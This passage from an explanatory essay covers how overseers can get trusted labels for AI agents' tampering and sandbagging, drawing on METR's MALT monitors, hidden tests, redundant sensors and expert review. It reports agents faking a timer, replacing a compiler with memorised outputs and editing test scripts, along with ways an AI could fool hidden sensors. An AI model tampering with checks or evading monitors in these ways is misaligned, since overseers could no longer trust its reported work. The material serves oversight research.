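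Only 171 of those 1,676 runs show a model misbehaving of its own accord. In the other 1,505, METR had told the model to misbehave. Reward hacking occurred in 103 of the 171, and some of the rest are mild, such as giving up on a task with most of the allowance unused.

METR found the natural cases by looking for anomalous scores, searching transcripts for words such as "cheating", "exploit" and "hack", and having language models pick out candidates. People reviewed every candidate before including it. The review makes the positive labels fairly reliable, but a run that involved cheating would not have reached a reviewer by this route if it had an ordinary score, contained none of the search words and looked innocent to the models. METR warns that the proportion of positives in MALT is a poor guide to how often such behaviour occurs.

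Some of the missing cases may be elsewhere in the dataset. METR estimates a 6% error rate for its unreviewed runs, which would mean nearly 500 wrong labels, almost three times the number of natural cases it confirmed.

METR used prompted runs to make up for this shortage, especially for sandbagging, since it had looked for natural examples of the more serious kinds and found none. It used Claude 3.7 Sonnet for all the sandbagging runs because that model followed instructions to sandbag more consistently than the others METR tried. The model often mentioned in its reasoning that the user had asked for sabotage, which would have given the answer away. METR therefore had a second model rewrite "I'm supposed to sabotage this" as something like "I want to sabotage this", and passed all the other reasoning through the same editor so that the editing itself would not be a clue. Staff checked a hundred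 runs and found no mistaken edits. If they chose those runs at random, the error rate could still be as high as about 3% by the 3/n rule.

METR acknowledges that the prompted misbehaviour is often obvious and that a model acting on its own might be subtler. Prompting also worked badly for reward hacking, so the dataset depends mostly on the small natural sample for that behaviour. A MALT label also isn't quite a trusted label about the outcome, because a run counts as positive if the model attempted the behaviour, even if the attempt failed.

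Reading a single transcript more carefully also has limits. A model that sandbags well may look just like a weaker model, and METR thinks some cases would show up only in a comparison across many tasks, or not at all.

METR built MALT to test monitors, language models that read transcripts and score how suspicious they look. METR estimates its staff could handle false alarms on about 5% of honest runs during one of its evaluations. At that rate, its best monitors caught 87% of reward hacking and 78% of sandbagging, but they missed some blatant cases. In one run, an agent asked to make a program faster replaced the clock so that the elapsed time looked a thousand times shorter. The monitor gave this run a suspicion score of zero and credited the agent with real improvements.

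A 5% false-alarm rate would be far too high for the hypothetical agent, because verifying the 4,950 false alarms at $500 each would cost about $2.5 million. The overseer has money for only 100 checks, so they would have to choose which episodes to verify even among the flagged ones.

### Choosing which episodes to check

Suppose the overseer has a suspicion score for every episode, perhaps from a monitor like METR's. The 1,000 episodes with the highest scores contain 500 of the 1,000 tampered ones, and the other 500 are among the remaining 99,000. The overseer checks 50 episodes picked at random from the top group and 50 picked at random from the rest. For now, assume that every check is correct. On average, the overseer finds about 25 tampered episodes in the top group and 0.25 in the rest, compared with one if all 100 checks were picked at random from the full set.

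This is an enormous improvement for anyone who needs examples of tampering. But 25 cases in 100 checks obviously doesn't mean that a quarter of the agent's work is tampered, so the overseer has to correct for the way the sample was chosen. Let N be the number of episodes, and let y_i be 1 if episode i is tampered and 0 if it is not. Let pi_i be the chance that episode i was checked. The weighted estimate of the base rate is:

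```
estimate  =  (1/N)  ×  sum over checked episodes of  y_i / pi_i
```

An episode with a 1-in-20 chance of selection counts as 20 episodes if it is selected and as zero if it isn't, so on average it counts once. Weighting every episode this way makes the estimate unbiased, meaning correct on average, provided that every episode has some chance of selection and the overseer knows that chance. MALT can't supply such an estimate, because nobody knows how likely a given run was to catch METR's attention through an odd score or a keyword.

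Machine learning researchers call this approach active testing. *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models* (2025) considers a pool of test questions whose answers are costly to label. At each step, the tester chooses a question with a probability that depends on how useful its label is expected to be. A plain average of the results would be biased, so the tester weights them. The correction is slightly more complicated than the formula above because each chosen question leaves the pool, which changes the probabilities for the rest.

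In theory, the corrected estimate is unbiased, and it varies less than an estimate from random sampling if the tester selects cases in proportion to their true errors (*Prediction-Powered Active Testing*, 2026). Those errors aren't known before labeling, so in practice the tester has to base the selection probabilities on something else. One baseline in *ProEval* (2026), for example, sets these probabilities with simple classifiers trained on the results of 11 models.

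Because the score is imperfect, the estimate in the invented example is almost never close to the true base rate of 1%, although it is correct on average. Each episode in the top group has a 1-in-20 chance of selection, so a tampered one counts for 20, and 25 of them add 500 to the estimated total. In the other group the chance is 50 in 99,000, so each tampered episode found there counts for 1,980. About 78% of the time the overseer finds none in that group and estimates the base rate at around 0.5%. About 20% of the time the overseer finds one and estimates it at around 2.5%.

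For estimating the base rate, this division of the checks is no better than choosing at random. With both methods, the standard deviation of the estimate, which measures how far it typically falls from the truth, is about one percentage point. A rule called Neyman allocation does better by making the number of checks in each group proportional to the group's size multiplied by the standard deviation of its outcomes. Here that means 7 checks in the top group and 93 elsewhere.

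| How the 100 checks are divided | Tampered episodes found, on average | Standard deviation of the estimated base rate |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 1 | 1.0 percentage point |
| 50 in the top group, 50 elsewhere | 25 | 1.0 percentage point |
| 7 in the top group, 93 elsewhere | 4 | 0.75 percentage points |
| All in the top group | 50 | no valid estimate |

So an overseer who wants examples of tampering should check very different episodes from one who wants to know how common tampering is. The calculation behind the third row also uses the true rate in each group, which a real overseer would have to guess. *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation* (2026) develops an approximate version of the rule for testing language models and compares it with uniform random sampling using 100 labels, the same number available to the invented overseer.

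Extreme weights also cause problems in real experiments. *Generative Active Testing* (2026) first picks a cluster of similar questions at random and then a question within it. Multiplying the two probabilities gave some questions a tiny chance of selection, which made the weighted estimate highly volatile, in what the paper calls a "variance explosion". In another of its experiments, on multiple-choice questions in their original form, active testing did significantly worse than random sampling with every selection rule tried.

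Weighting cannot make up for tampering that the score misses. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one of the 500 tampered episodes outside the top group, the overseer would need to check about 594 episodes there, at a cost of $297,000. Nearly all the tampered examples the overseer does find are of a kind the score already picks up, so a detector trained on them may become very good at catching that kind without getting any better at catching others.

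Verification errors also matter more when the overseer chooses suspicious episodes to check. If a $500 check uncovers only 60% of tampering, as assumed earlier, the 50 checks in the top group will expose 15 of the 25 tampered episodes and pass the other 10 as honest. Then 10 of the 35 episodes labeled "honest", more than a quarter, are mislabeled. In a random sample of 100, fewer than 1 in 200 of the "honest" labels would be wrong. An overseer who checks the most suspicious episodes should therefore spend more on each one before labeling it honest.

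### When a computer can check the answer

For some tasks, verification in depth costs almost nothing. If an AI has to prove a mathematical statement, it can write the proof in a language such as Lean, in which a computer checks that every step follows from the rules. The checker doesn't need to know how the AI found the proof, and no person has to understand it. The same method works for programs if somebody can state exactly what the program should do. Here is the addition task from earlier, written in Lean:

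```lean
def add (x y : Nat) : Nat := x + y

theorem add_correct (x y : Nat) : add x y = x + y := rfl
```

The second line is the claim that `add` gives the right answer for every pair of natural numbers, and `rfl` is the proof. The doubling program that passed both tests could not pass this check, because the statement would be false. An AI may need a lot of work to find a proof, but a computer can usually check it with much less, and checking doesn't get harder when the proof's author is more cunning.

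A person still has to read the statement being proved. If the specification for sorting a list requires only that the output be in ascending order, a program that always returns an empty list meets it. The specification should also require the output to contain the same items as the input. The reader also has to check the definitions, because an agent that is allowed to edit them could change what "ascending" means. Finally, the reader has to check that the proof doesn't rely on an extra assumption the agent added. This is quick because Lean can list the assumptions behind a theorem.

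A proof is evidence that the work succeeded, but a missing proof isn't evidence that it failed, because a correct program can be hard to prove correct. Proof checking therefore supplies plenty of real positives but few confirmed fakes. It also works only for claims that people can state formally, which rules out checking whether a web page is easy to use or whether the diamond is still in the vault. Even when a proof shows that a piece of code is correct, it doesn't show that the agent installed that code on the company's server.

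Suppose 2,000 of the hypothetical agent's 100,000 episodes have complete formal specifications, and the agent has to submit a proof with each. The overseer can check every proof for little more than the cost of computer time. But the agent gains nothing by fooling the visible tests in those episodes, so they may contain no tampering, and a perfect record there would be no evidence about the other 98,000.

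## Hidden and redundant sensors

A sensor can cover every episode as it happens, whereas investigators can verify only a small share of an agent's work and their labels may arrive weeks late. For the invented coding agent, the $20,000 hidden sensor comes to 20 cents an episode, compared with $50 for an expert label and $500 for verification in depth. The sensor might be a second set of tests that the agent never sees, or a recorder outside the agent's machine that logs its network traffic. Its readings are much weaker evidence than an investigator's verdict, so the overseer needs some reason to expect them to be right when the ordinary measurements are wrong.

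Hidden and redundant sensors may be informative for different reasons. Training has rewarded the AI for making other measurements look good, but has not pushed it towards fooling a hidden sensor. Redundant sensors are hard to fool perfectly all at once, and an imperfect attempt leaves them in disagreement. They can therefore work even if the AI knows exactly where they are, whereas a hidden sensor loses its value once the AI has been trained against it.

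### Why an AI might leave a hidden sensor alone

A post about the diamond vault, *Some Hacky ELK Ideas*, sets out the case for hidden sensors formally. A planner searches for actions that will make the visible sensors show a diamond. Let A be a plan, V the visible readings that follow it and u(V) a score for how good those readings look:

```
chosen plan  =  the A with the highest expected value of u(V)
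```

This formula doesn't include the hidden readings, so a plan that fools only the visible cameras gets the same score as one that fools the hidden cameras too. If fooling the hidden cameras takes any effort that could have made the visible fake more reliable, the planner will fool only the visible ones. The overseer can then compare the two sets of readings and treat a mismatch as a sign of tampering. In the post's version, the predictor has learned to forecast the hidden readings and only the planner ignores them, so the overseer can spot the mismatch before anyone carries out the plan.

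A plan can still fool a hidden sensor by accident. One commenter imagines two identical cameras on the ceiling, one of them hidden. A screen placed far below them will show both the same false picture. Another commenter adds that more visible cameras make this worse. An AI can fool one camera by covering its lens, but the easiest way to fool a whole grid of cameras may be to make a counterfeit diamond, which would fool any hidden camera as well. The hidden sensor should therefore measure something the visible sensors don't. In a vault full of cameras, for example, it could measure weight.

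The argument also covers only tampering by the planner. A thief who wants to deceive the owner has reason to fool all the sensors. The post suggests looking for some detail the thief doesn't know about, such as a tiny flaw in the diamond, which a fake picture would probably lack. This fails if the thief copied the picture from the real diamond or put up the screen before the overseer took any readings.

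### Whether a sensor can stay hidden

In 2022 the Alignment Research Center invited the public to propose solutions to ELK. It received 197 proposals and awarded $274,000, according to *ELK prize results*. Some proposals added sensors or made sensors harder to tamper with.

One proposal was to install extra sensors that the AI never has to predict, and to show their readings to the people who write the training answers. They would then catch some tampering that the ordinary camera misses. Training on their answers would correct a reporter that only predicted what someone watching the camera would say.

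Christiano's counterexample is a better human simulator. It predicts the readings of all the sensors, including the extra ones, and gives the answer a person would reach after seeing them all. This reporter would fit the training answers perfectly, and might need little more computation than the original human simulator. The AI might notice the extra sensors without being told about them, or work out from the overseers' past behaviour where they probably are. If it is unsure whether a sensor exists, it can predict what the sensor would show and assume that a person saw the reading.

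A more ambitious proposal is to train a model to predict the readings of hypothetical sensors, which nobody has installed. The overseer repeatedly installs a real sensor at a random position and angle, and trains the model to predict its reading from six numbers describing the placement. The overseer could then search the hypothetical sensors for one whose predicted reading would change a person's mind about the diamond, such as a floor sensor showing that a visitor left heavier than they arrived.

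Christiano sees two problems with this. All the training examples come from sensors that existed, so a model that can tell which sensors exist has had no training in predicting what a nonexistent sensor would show. Given a description of a missing sensor, it might infer that something odd has happened to the data and make a strange prediction.

The other problem is that some tampering might not show on any sensor. Christiano's extreme example is an army of tiny machines that replace everything in the room with fakes and respond convincingly to any experiment. In a more realistic case, the AI looks for sensors and tampers with every one it finds. It would have tampered with the hypothetical sensor too, so a correct prediction of its reading may still give a false picture of the room.

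Christiano claims that these failures are possible but doesn't estimate how likely they are. In the comments, a supporter of the proposals replied that overseers control the AI's training data. If all of that data was collected before a sensor was installed, the AI is unlikely to have learned to allow for that particular sensor. The overseers can also leave records of their own past actions out of the data. To teach a model about missing sensors, they could record a scene with a microphone in place, then train the model to predict the recording from footage taken when the microphone wasn't there.

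A further reply was that such a model may simply learn to predict whatever procedure produced the recordings. It is also hard to keep an AI ignorant of a whole kind of sensor, because an AI that knows a lot about human civilisation will know that people can build microphones.

Controlling the training data is therefore a good way to protect a specific secret. Overseers can easily keep a coding agent from learning the contents of a test file that somebody wrote last week, but they can't realistically keep it from learning that software teams use hidden tests. An agent that expects such tests but can't guess their contents may find that doing the task properly is the surest way to pass them, though it may also tamper more carefully. The Alignment Research Center responds only briefly to such proposals because it is mainly interested in cases where overseers cannot prevent tampering. That focus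 is reasonable for worst-case research, but it isn't evidence that sensors fail on current coding agents.

### How training uses up the secret

When a hidden sensor reveals tampering, developers will want to fix the AI, most obviously by adding the sensor's reading to the reward. This also rewards the AI for fooling that sensor, so the reading becomes another ordinary measurement.

Developers can also lose the benefit of a hidden sensor without training on its readings, if they use the readings to decide which version of an AI to keep. Suppose the hypothetical overseer tests 20 versions of the coding agent, all of which tamper, and each has a 5% chance of getting past the hidden sensor by luck. The chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95^20, or 64%. An overseer who keeps testing until a version passes may well end up with a tampering agent, even though the sensor catches tampering 95%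 of the time.

Commenters on *Some Hacky ELK Ideas* discuss how quickly a hidden sensor loses its value. One describes it as a precaution that works once: if it shows that a project has failed, the team should stop. The post's author agrees. A second commenter thinks the sensor loses its value gradually. Each system it catches is a sign that this way of building AI tends to produce tampering, so the next system to pass is more likely to be one that fools the sensor. A pass would still be meaningful evidence for a while, especially if the developers had switched to a completely different approach rather than adjusting the old system until the mismatch went away. The first commenter accepts this reasoning but worries that a team planning to repeat the process would do so too often. The second also suggests keeping several layers of hidden sensors and checking the next layer only when a system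 seems honest on the previous one.

*Validating against a misalignment detector is very different* uses an analogy to distinguish checking from training. Someone who needs a French speaker can ask passers-by to translate a phrase, and the first to succeed will probably speak French. But if a poster offers a million pounds for translating a particular phrase, people who don't speak French will look up the answer. The winner is then no more likely to speak French than any other passer-by.

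However, a weak test is still weak when it is kept secret. The post considers the objection that perhaps only 1% of candidate models are aligned (they pursue what their developers intend), and that aligned models are only twice as likely to pass as the others. A model that passes would then have about a 2% chance of being aligned.

A response, *when is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, argues that developers have many imperfect signs of alignment and already train on some of them. It argues that they should train on some and reserve others, because their ability to measure alignment depends on what they leave out of training. For an overseer with several sensors, it would make sense to train on those that are easy to replace and reserve the rest.

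### Hidden tests for coding agents

Software tests are the easiest hidden sensors to study. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2026), a benchmark first released in 2025, gave AI agents hard programming-contest problems in a folder where cheating was easy, because the agents could read and edit both the test cases and the script that ran them. The researchers removed a random 30% of each problem's tests, up to 10, without telling the agents. They ran three commercial agents: Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4, Codex with GPT-5, and Gemini CLI with Gemini 2.5 Pro.

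The main results cover 145 problems, excluding nine whose tests rejected some valid answers or broke the problem's own rules. Hidden tests would not help with those nine, because they come from the same faulty source.

| Agent | Honest solution that failed only hidden tests | Flawed solution or other misbehaviour that passed every test |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 1.4% (2 problems) | 2.1% (3 problems) |
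| Codex | 0.7% (1 problem) | 0% |
| Gemini CLI | 0.7% (1 problem) | 4.1% (6 problems) |

Gemini's figure is misleading for an overseer who cares about outcomes. In all six cases the agent edited or deleted the testing script but submitted a correct program, so the hidden tests correctly passed it. The three Claude solutions were real misses because they took shortcuts that happened to work on the available tests. Such shortcuts include solving small inputs by trying every possibility and returning a fixed answer for large ones.

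Across all three agents, eight flawed programs passed the visible tests, and the hidden tests caught five of them. The hidden tests also flagged four honest attempts, each of which failed a single test because it was too slow or missed an unusual case. Gabor and colleagues are looking for reward hacking, so they count these four as false positives. The flags are still correct as labels of the outcome, because those programs don't do the whole job.

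Eight programs are too few to give a reliable catch rate. Apart from some spot checks, the researchers also read solutions to only 27 problems. They chose solutions that at least one of their methods had flagged and some that an AI judge had called shortcuts, so other flawed programs may have passed unnoticed. AI judges that read the code were very effective on these problems, and the hidden tests added little. But hidden tests are usually cheaper than an AI judge, and instructions planted in the code can't change their results, so Gabor and colleagues suggest using the tests as a first filter.

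They blame the three misses on a poor distribution of test cases. Hidden tests drawn at random from the same collection as the visible ones stay secret, but both sets lack any kind of input missing from the collection. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) uses hidden tests that deliberately differ from the visible ones. Each of its 30 tasks asks an agent to build a whole system, such as a database or an operating-system kernel. The visible tests check one feature at a time, and the hidden tests check whether the features work together, as the specification requires. Every task has a reference program that passes both sets.

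All the agents scored nearly perfectly on the visible tests but often much lower on the hidden ones. This gap grew by 27 or 28 percentage points for each tenfold increase in code size, although size explained only about a fifth of the variation. One database passed every visible test but only 35% of the hidden ones because its features couldn't share information, although each worked separately.

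In the most blatant case, Codex produced a 2,900-line table of stored results instead of a compiler. It had made the table by running the visible test programs through an existing compiler. The table scored 97% on the visible tests and 0% on the hidden ones. Earlier in the same run, Codex had written a real compiler that scored 53% on the visible tests and 43% on the hidden ones, but the search procedure used only the visible scores and discarded it.

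Deliberate exploits like this were rare. Most of the gap came from programs whose parts didn't fit together, which Zhao and colleagues also call reward hacking. An overseer who wants outcome labels doesn't need to decide whether that term is right, since the program fails either way. But a small gap doesn't prove that a program is correct, because the hidden tests can't cover every use.

### Disagreement as a free label

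Roger and colleagues describe how redundant sensors can reveal a failed attempt at tampering. Some measurements may show success while others show failure, whereas all of them should show failure when an honest plan goes wrong. If an AI hacks one of two cameras, for example, the footage won't match. Even a single camera may work if its video contains enough detail for a fake to have inconsistencies.

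Their technique, probing for evidence of tampering, uses failed attempts to learn what successful ones look like:

1. Train a language model to predict all the measurements, on both trusted and untrusted examples.
2. Freeze the model and record its internal activity at the point where it predicts whether every measurement will be positive.
3. Label the trusted examples "consistent" and the untrusted examples with conflicting measurements "inconsistent". Leave out all other untrusted examples.
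4. Train a probe to tell these two groups apart from the model's internal activity.
5. Run the probe on untrusted examples in which every measurement is positive. Those that resemble the inconsistent group are probably fake positives.

The labels in step 3 cost nothing because they come from the measurements. Nobody has to investigate the diamond data's approximately 3,000 inconsistent untrusted examples. The method assumes that inconsistency means tampering, and that partial and complete tampering look similar enough inside the model for the probe to recognise both.

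| Dataset | Does inconsistency mean tampering? | Result of the probe |
|---|---|---|
| Diamond in a vault | Yes | AUROC of 0.93, far above the simple methods |
| Generated stories | Usually | Best technique tested, but short of the ceiling |
| Text properties | No, it often happens by chance | Above the simple methods, well below the ceiling |
| Function correctness | No, ordinary bugs cause it | Worse than the simple methods |

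The results fit the first assumption well. The function data has by far the most free labels, with about 46,000 untrusted programs that pass some tests and fail others. But a program that handles most inputs and fails on an empty list just has a bug, so the probe learns to recognise bugs. Roger and colleagues are less sure of this explanation, because their models also struggled to predict the measurements on the text and function data.

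They also tried giving the probe more data. Adding untrusted examples in which every measurement was positive didn't work, because that meant labeling the fake positives among them "consistent". Adding examples in which every measurement was negative did about as well as the original method on the diamonds, but not on the stories.

Free labels may run out in a real system. If developers penalise an AI whenever its measurements conflict, it will make fewer failed attempts at tampering, and the tampering that remains will fool every sensor. Roger and colleagues suggest having people create partial tampering, or training a copy of the AI with a weaker penalty and running it somewhere safe.

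One reader of the paper, who still found the problem worth studying, raised the broader objection that redundant measurements may be impossible to build for most of the important work people want from AI. Roger and colleagues think robust measurements are possible for many tasks with concrete, short-term results, such as running a power plant, where meters can show whether it is generating electricity. They agree that the method won't help with something like alignment research if people can recognise good work only once the whole problem is solved. The invented coding agent's work probably includes both kinds of task. Several sensors can check whether a payment system charges the right amount, but it is hard to think of any that would show whether the code will be easy to maintain in five years.

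### When every sensor fails together

Agreement among sensors is weaker evidence against tampering than it seems. The Alignment Research Center's *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?* explains that untampered readings are consistent because they reflect the same world, but tampered readings can also be consistent because someone designed them to be.

Suppose three sensors each miss 20% of the invented agent's tampering. If their misses are independent, all three miss 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.8%, which is 8 of the agent's 1,000 tampered episodes. Now suppose that in 10% of tampered episodes one trick defeats all three, and that in the rest they miss independently as before:

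```
share missed by all three  =  0.10  +  0.90 × 0.008  =  0.107
```

That is about 11%, or 107 episodes. A fourth sensor with the same weakness would reduce this to 101, and no number of such sensors could bring it below 100. For a coding agent, the common cause might be a log that every sensor reads and the agent can edit. It could also be an honest mistake, for example if the person who wrote all the tests misread the specification.

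There is good evidence of common-cause failure among AI judges, which overseers sometimes use in groups as if they were separate sensors. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine language models from seven families 1,000 questions about how one sentence relates to another, such as whether it follows from or contradicts it, and counted the majority answer of 100 people as correct. All nine models were wrong on 51 questions, whereas fewer than one such case would be expected if their errors were independent. When the models were unanimous, they were right 91% of the time, but nine equally accurate, independent judges should almost always have been right.

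Kohli converts this overlap into a number of effective votes. If k is the number of judges and r the average correlation between their errors, the formula is:

```
effective votes  =  k / (1 + (k − 1) × r)
```

Nine judges with a correlation of 0.39 are worth about 2.2 independent votes. Adding more similarly correlated judges can't raise that number above 1/r, or about 2.6. Kohli finds that only a small part of the panel's shortfall comes from questions that are hard for everyone. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), ten judges on a different task are worth about 3.5 independent ones. Changing the model family, the prompt style or the random seed used in training did not remove their shared errors.

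Physical sensors can be less alike than language models, so these figures don't carry over directly. To estimate how much the sensors' errors overlap, an overseer needs some episodes whose true outcome is known from another source. How often the sensors agree isn't enough, because they also agree when they are all right.

### False flags and running costs

Even a low error rate produces many false flags when a sensor covers 100,000 episodes. If the hidden sensor wrongly flags 1% of the 99,000 honest episodes and catches 80% of the 1,000 tampered ones, it raises 990 false flags and 800 correct ones, so about 45% of its flags are right. Verifying all 1,790 flagged episodes in depth would cost $895,000 at $500 each, and expert labels would cost $89,500 at $50 each. The overseer can't afford either, because it has only $30,000 left after buying the sensor.

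More sensors can help, depending on how the overseer combines them. The table below assumes that each sensor has the same error rates and that false alarms are independent. The figures in its third column also account for the trick that defeats every sensor in 10% of tampered episodes.

| Rule for flagging an episode | Caught, independent misses | Caught, with a common cause | False flags |
|---|---|---|---|
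| One sensor reports failure | 800 | 720 | 990 |
| Any of three reports failure | 992 | 893 | 2,940 |
| At least two of three report failure | 896 | 806 | about 30 |

Flagging work only when at least two of the three sensors report failure removes nearly all the false flags and still catches more tampering than one sensor does. This depends heavily on false alarms being independent. If an overloaded test machine makes all three sensors report failure on honest work, there will be far more than 30 false flags. Three separate sensors would also cost $60,000, which is more than the whole budget.

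An overseer can use one sensor to estimate the base rate without investigating every flag, if its error rates are known. The method is to subtract the expected false alarms and then allow for the missed cases:

```
base rate  =  (share flagged − false-alarm rate) / (catch rate − false-alarm rate)
           =  (1.79% − 1%) / (80% − 1%)  =  1%
```

This gives the right answer for the invented agent, but the result is very sensitive to the false-alarm rate. An overseer who believed that rate was 1.5% would estimate a base rate of 0.37%. Even 1,000 episodes known to be honest would typically leave the false-alarm rate uncertain by about ±0.3 percentage points. Sensor readings can therefore serve as trusted labels only after the overseer has checked the sensor against better labels.

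The $20,000 price covers installation. For hidden tests, that includes writing the tests and confirming that a correct program passes them. Keeping the sensor secret takes ongoing work. The overseer has to keep the sensor's code and results out of any files the agent can read and out of transcripts that developers might later use for training. People who adjust the agent shouldn't see individual results either, or they may gradually tune it to pass.

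Sensors also need upkeep. When the specification changes, the old hidden tests wrongly flag correct programs until somebody rewrites the tests. If details of a hidden sensor leak or the developers train on its readings, a replacement costs the hypothetical overseer another $20,000, which leaves $10,000 for everything else.

The remaining drawback is that the AI can't learn from data the overseer withholds. Zhao and colleagues measured something close to this by adding visible tests that combined several features and still using the original hidden tests for the final score. On the database task, the gap between visible and hidden scores fell from 35 percentage points to 9, so withholding such tests had hurt the agent's work. On the C compiler, the gap grew by 25 points as the agent struggled to satisfy conflicting demands, and on several other tasks it hardly changed.

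## Labels from experts

An expert label is a qualified person's opinion on whether a piece of work succeeded, given after studying the output and any accompanying material for minutes or hours. For example, an experienced engineer can read a program's code and give a useful opinion on whether it will still be easy to maintain in five years, which no hidden test can show. An expert label costs much less than an investigation because the expert doesn't rerun anything or look for evidence beyond the material provided.

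Experts can also judge a random sample of the AI's real work, but their judgments may be wrong, especially when an output looks right but isn't.

### Turning an opinion into a label

The first step is to find a qualified expert. *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (2025) uses statistical signals to pick out suspicious test questions for experts to examine. For a Thai-language exam, the expert was a native speaker, who found ambiguities and cultural biases that other people often miss even with translation software. In a set of school mathematics problems, an expert used the signals to find 16 invalid questions that remained after an earlier revision.

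The expert also shouldn't know which answer anyone hopes for. In *Is This Evidence Decision-Critical?* (2026), a study of decisions made under written rules, three reviewers separately examined 400 cases, each with an altered piece of evidence. They couldn't see the reference answers, the verdicts of AI models or one another's answers, and they learned the intended effect of each alteration only after making a first judgement. They then settled their disagreements by referring to the text and recorded their reasons.

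*NumTrace* (2026), a test of AI financial analysts, was less strict in one of its checks, letting the expert see labels from two language models while deciding on the final label. This probably saves time, but it also makes it easy to go along with the models. The expert still found errors in both directions in the automatic scoring.

Paying more for correct labels can encourage care. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) paid students to judge whether programs were correct. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, trains a model to give answers that people approve of. Students who were fully confident earned $9 for a correct verdict and $1 for a wrong one. Those who were 75% confident earned $4 if correct and $2 if wrong, and those who were unsure earned $2.

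This bonus scheme rewards overconfidence. A student who thinks the odds are even would earn $5 on average by claiming certainty but only $3 by claiming 75%. Wen and colleagues wanted to discourage students from staying undecided, and they warn against reading the confidence figures as probabilities.

Paying bonuses for accuracy also requires someone who already knows the right answers. Wen and colleagues had official tests for every program. The hypothetical overseer has no such tests, but could slip a few episodes with known outcomes into each expert's pile and pay bonuses on those.

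### How far GPQA's experts agreed

GPQA shows how much work a careful expert label can take. Rein, Hou and colleagues released this set of very difficult multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry in 2023. One expert wrote each question, and another in the same field tried to answer it. After one round of revision, a third expert tried. Three skilled people from other fields also tried. They could search the web but got only 34% right, according to Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond Benchmark*, compared with the 25% expected from guessing among four options.

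Experts who answered GPQA's questions chose the question writer's answer 65% of the time across the complete collection, according to a post on an NYU site by one of the dataset's creators. An expert can get a good question wrong, so the team read every response. In a quarter of the disagreements, the answering expert had admitted or described a mistake of their own. Counting these as agreements raises the rate to 74%. The team could identify these mistakes only because it had asked for explanations as well as answers.

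Most people who use GPQA use its "diamond" set of 198 questions. For each of these, either both answering experts chose the writer's answer, or one did and the other made a clear mistake. The creator still expects some errors. Two experts guessing at random would both pick a wrong official answer only 1 time in 16, but two experts who share the writer's misconception would pick it every time. Agreement on the answer also doesn't show that the question is sound. One physics question misuses a technical term and contains a wrong formula, yet a physicist who contacted the team could still tell which option was correct.

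The project cost about $120,000, not counting the creator's salary, and paid its experts almost $100 an hour on average. The creator roughly estimates that each question took two hours of work, or around $200. That includes 30 minutes to write the question, 15 minutes for each of the two expert answers and 20 minutes for each of the three non-expert answers. Dividing the whole budget by only the 198 questions in the diamond set gives about $600 a question, which is more than the invented overseer pays to verify an episode in depth.

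### What auditors found in Humanity's Last Exam

For *Humanity's Last Exam*, Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025) offered a $500,000 prize pool and accepted questions that the leading AI models of the time got wrong. One to three experts then reviewed each question. According to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*, the reviewers spent only a few minutes on each question and didn't have to check the answer fully.

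The article's headline figure comes from FutureHouse, which builds AI systems for searching scientific literature. Using human review and AI analysis, FutureHouse judged about 29% of the biology and chemistry answers to be incorrect or misleading in light of published research. Scale AI, which created the exam with the Center for AI Safety, later ran its own check and put the error rate at 18%. Both figures are high for questions that experts had already reviewed.

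The organisers probably made this worse by keeping only questions that models failed, because a model almost always "fails" a question whose official answer is wrong. Suppose that 5% of submitted questions have wrong official answers and that models can solve 80% of the sound ones. Out of 100 submissions, the filter keeps 19 sound questions and all 5 bad ones, so about 21% of the remaining questions are bad. An overseer who keeps only the episodes where an expert disagrees with the detector would collect expert mistakes in the same way.

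In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) reviewed all 2,500 questions in Humanity's Last Exam. Outside experts judged the question, the answer and the worked explanation separately. Several AI models attempted each question eight times, and in-house experts made the final decision. When a question seemed repairable, two teams independently proposed corrections, and the in-house experts chose between them or combined them. Of the 2,500 questions, 668 passed unchanged, 1,143 needed repairs and 689 remained uncertain. Some repairs affected only the explanation, so the 73% of questions that were repaired or left uncertain did not all have wrong answers.

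The corrections raised GPT-5.2's score from 14% to 52% on text-only questions whose wording or answer had changed. Some of that rise may be circular because the reviewers used models' answers as part of their evidence, although experts made the final decisions.

One correction concerns a technique in which a small AI model drafts text and a larger one accepts or rejects each piece. The question was how often the larger model would accept a draft if the two models were identical. The original answer was "less than always", because computer chips introduce tiny numerical differences. Zhai and colleagues changed it to "always", which is correct in theory. The first expert's answer was reasonable, and clearer instructions about whether to answer in theory or in practice might have prevented the disagreement.

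Fields also differ in how often experts can reach a verdict. Among the questions that failed the first check, Zhai and colleagues found 37% of the mathematics answers wrong and could settle nearly all the rest, but most answers in engineering and the humanities remained uncertain. An overseer should therefore let experts answer "can't tell" and shouldn't count those episodes as honest.

Error rates can be much lower when the task is narrow. A financial analyst with eight years' experience checked 853 parts of *NumTrace*'s reference answers and found 96.1% correct, or 99.2% counting only the values. But even that error rate is too high for measuring a base rate of 1%, as with METR's unreviewed runs.

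### What an expert's time costs

Companies now recruit professionals by the hour to train and test AI models. One of the largest, Mercor, pays around 30,000 people, including doctors, lawyers and cooks, according to Advisor Perspectives' *Some AI Gig Workers Make $1,000 an Hour. Can That Last?* (2026). Mercor's *STEM PhDs and Technical Domain Experts* advertises work at $55 to $80 an hour, and its *Expert Model Trainer* listing offers $50 to $140. Other Mercor listings, which gadallon quotes in *Is Mercor the Future of the (White Collar) Gig Economy?*, show how much pay depends on the specialty:

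| Expert | Hourly pay | Time that $50 buys at this rate |
|---|---|---|
| Biology PhD with laboratory experience | $60–$80 | 38–50 minutes |
| Specialist in the version-control program Git | $90–$150 | 20–33 minutes |
| Finance expert | $150 | 20 minutes |
| US physician or physician assistant | $200 | 15 minutes |
| The highest earners in the trade | $1,000 | 3 minutes |

Customers pay more than the expert receives. Sacra, a company-research site, reports that contractors get 60–70% of what customers spend through Mercor, and that experts have earned more than $85 an hour on average. At those rates, an hour of an average expert's time would cost the customer at least $120 to $140, so the $50 assumed for one label pays for 25 minutes at most. That should be enough time to label a short program, but not a log of several hours' work.

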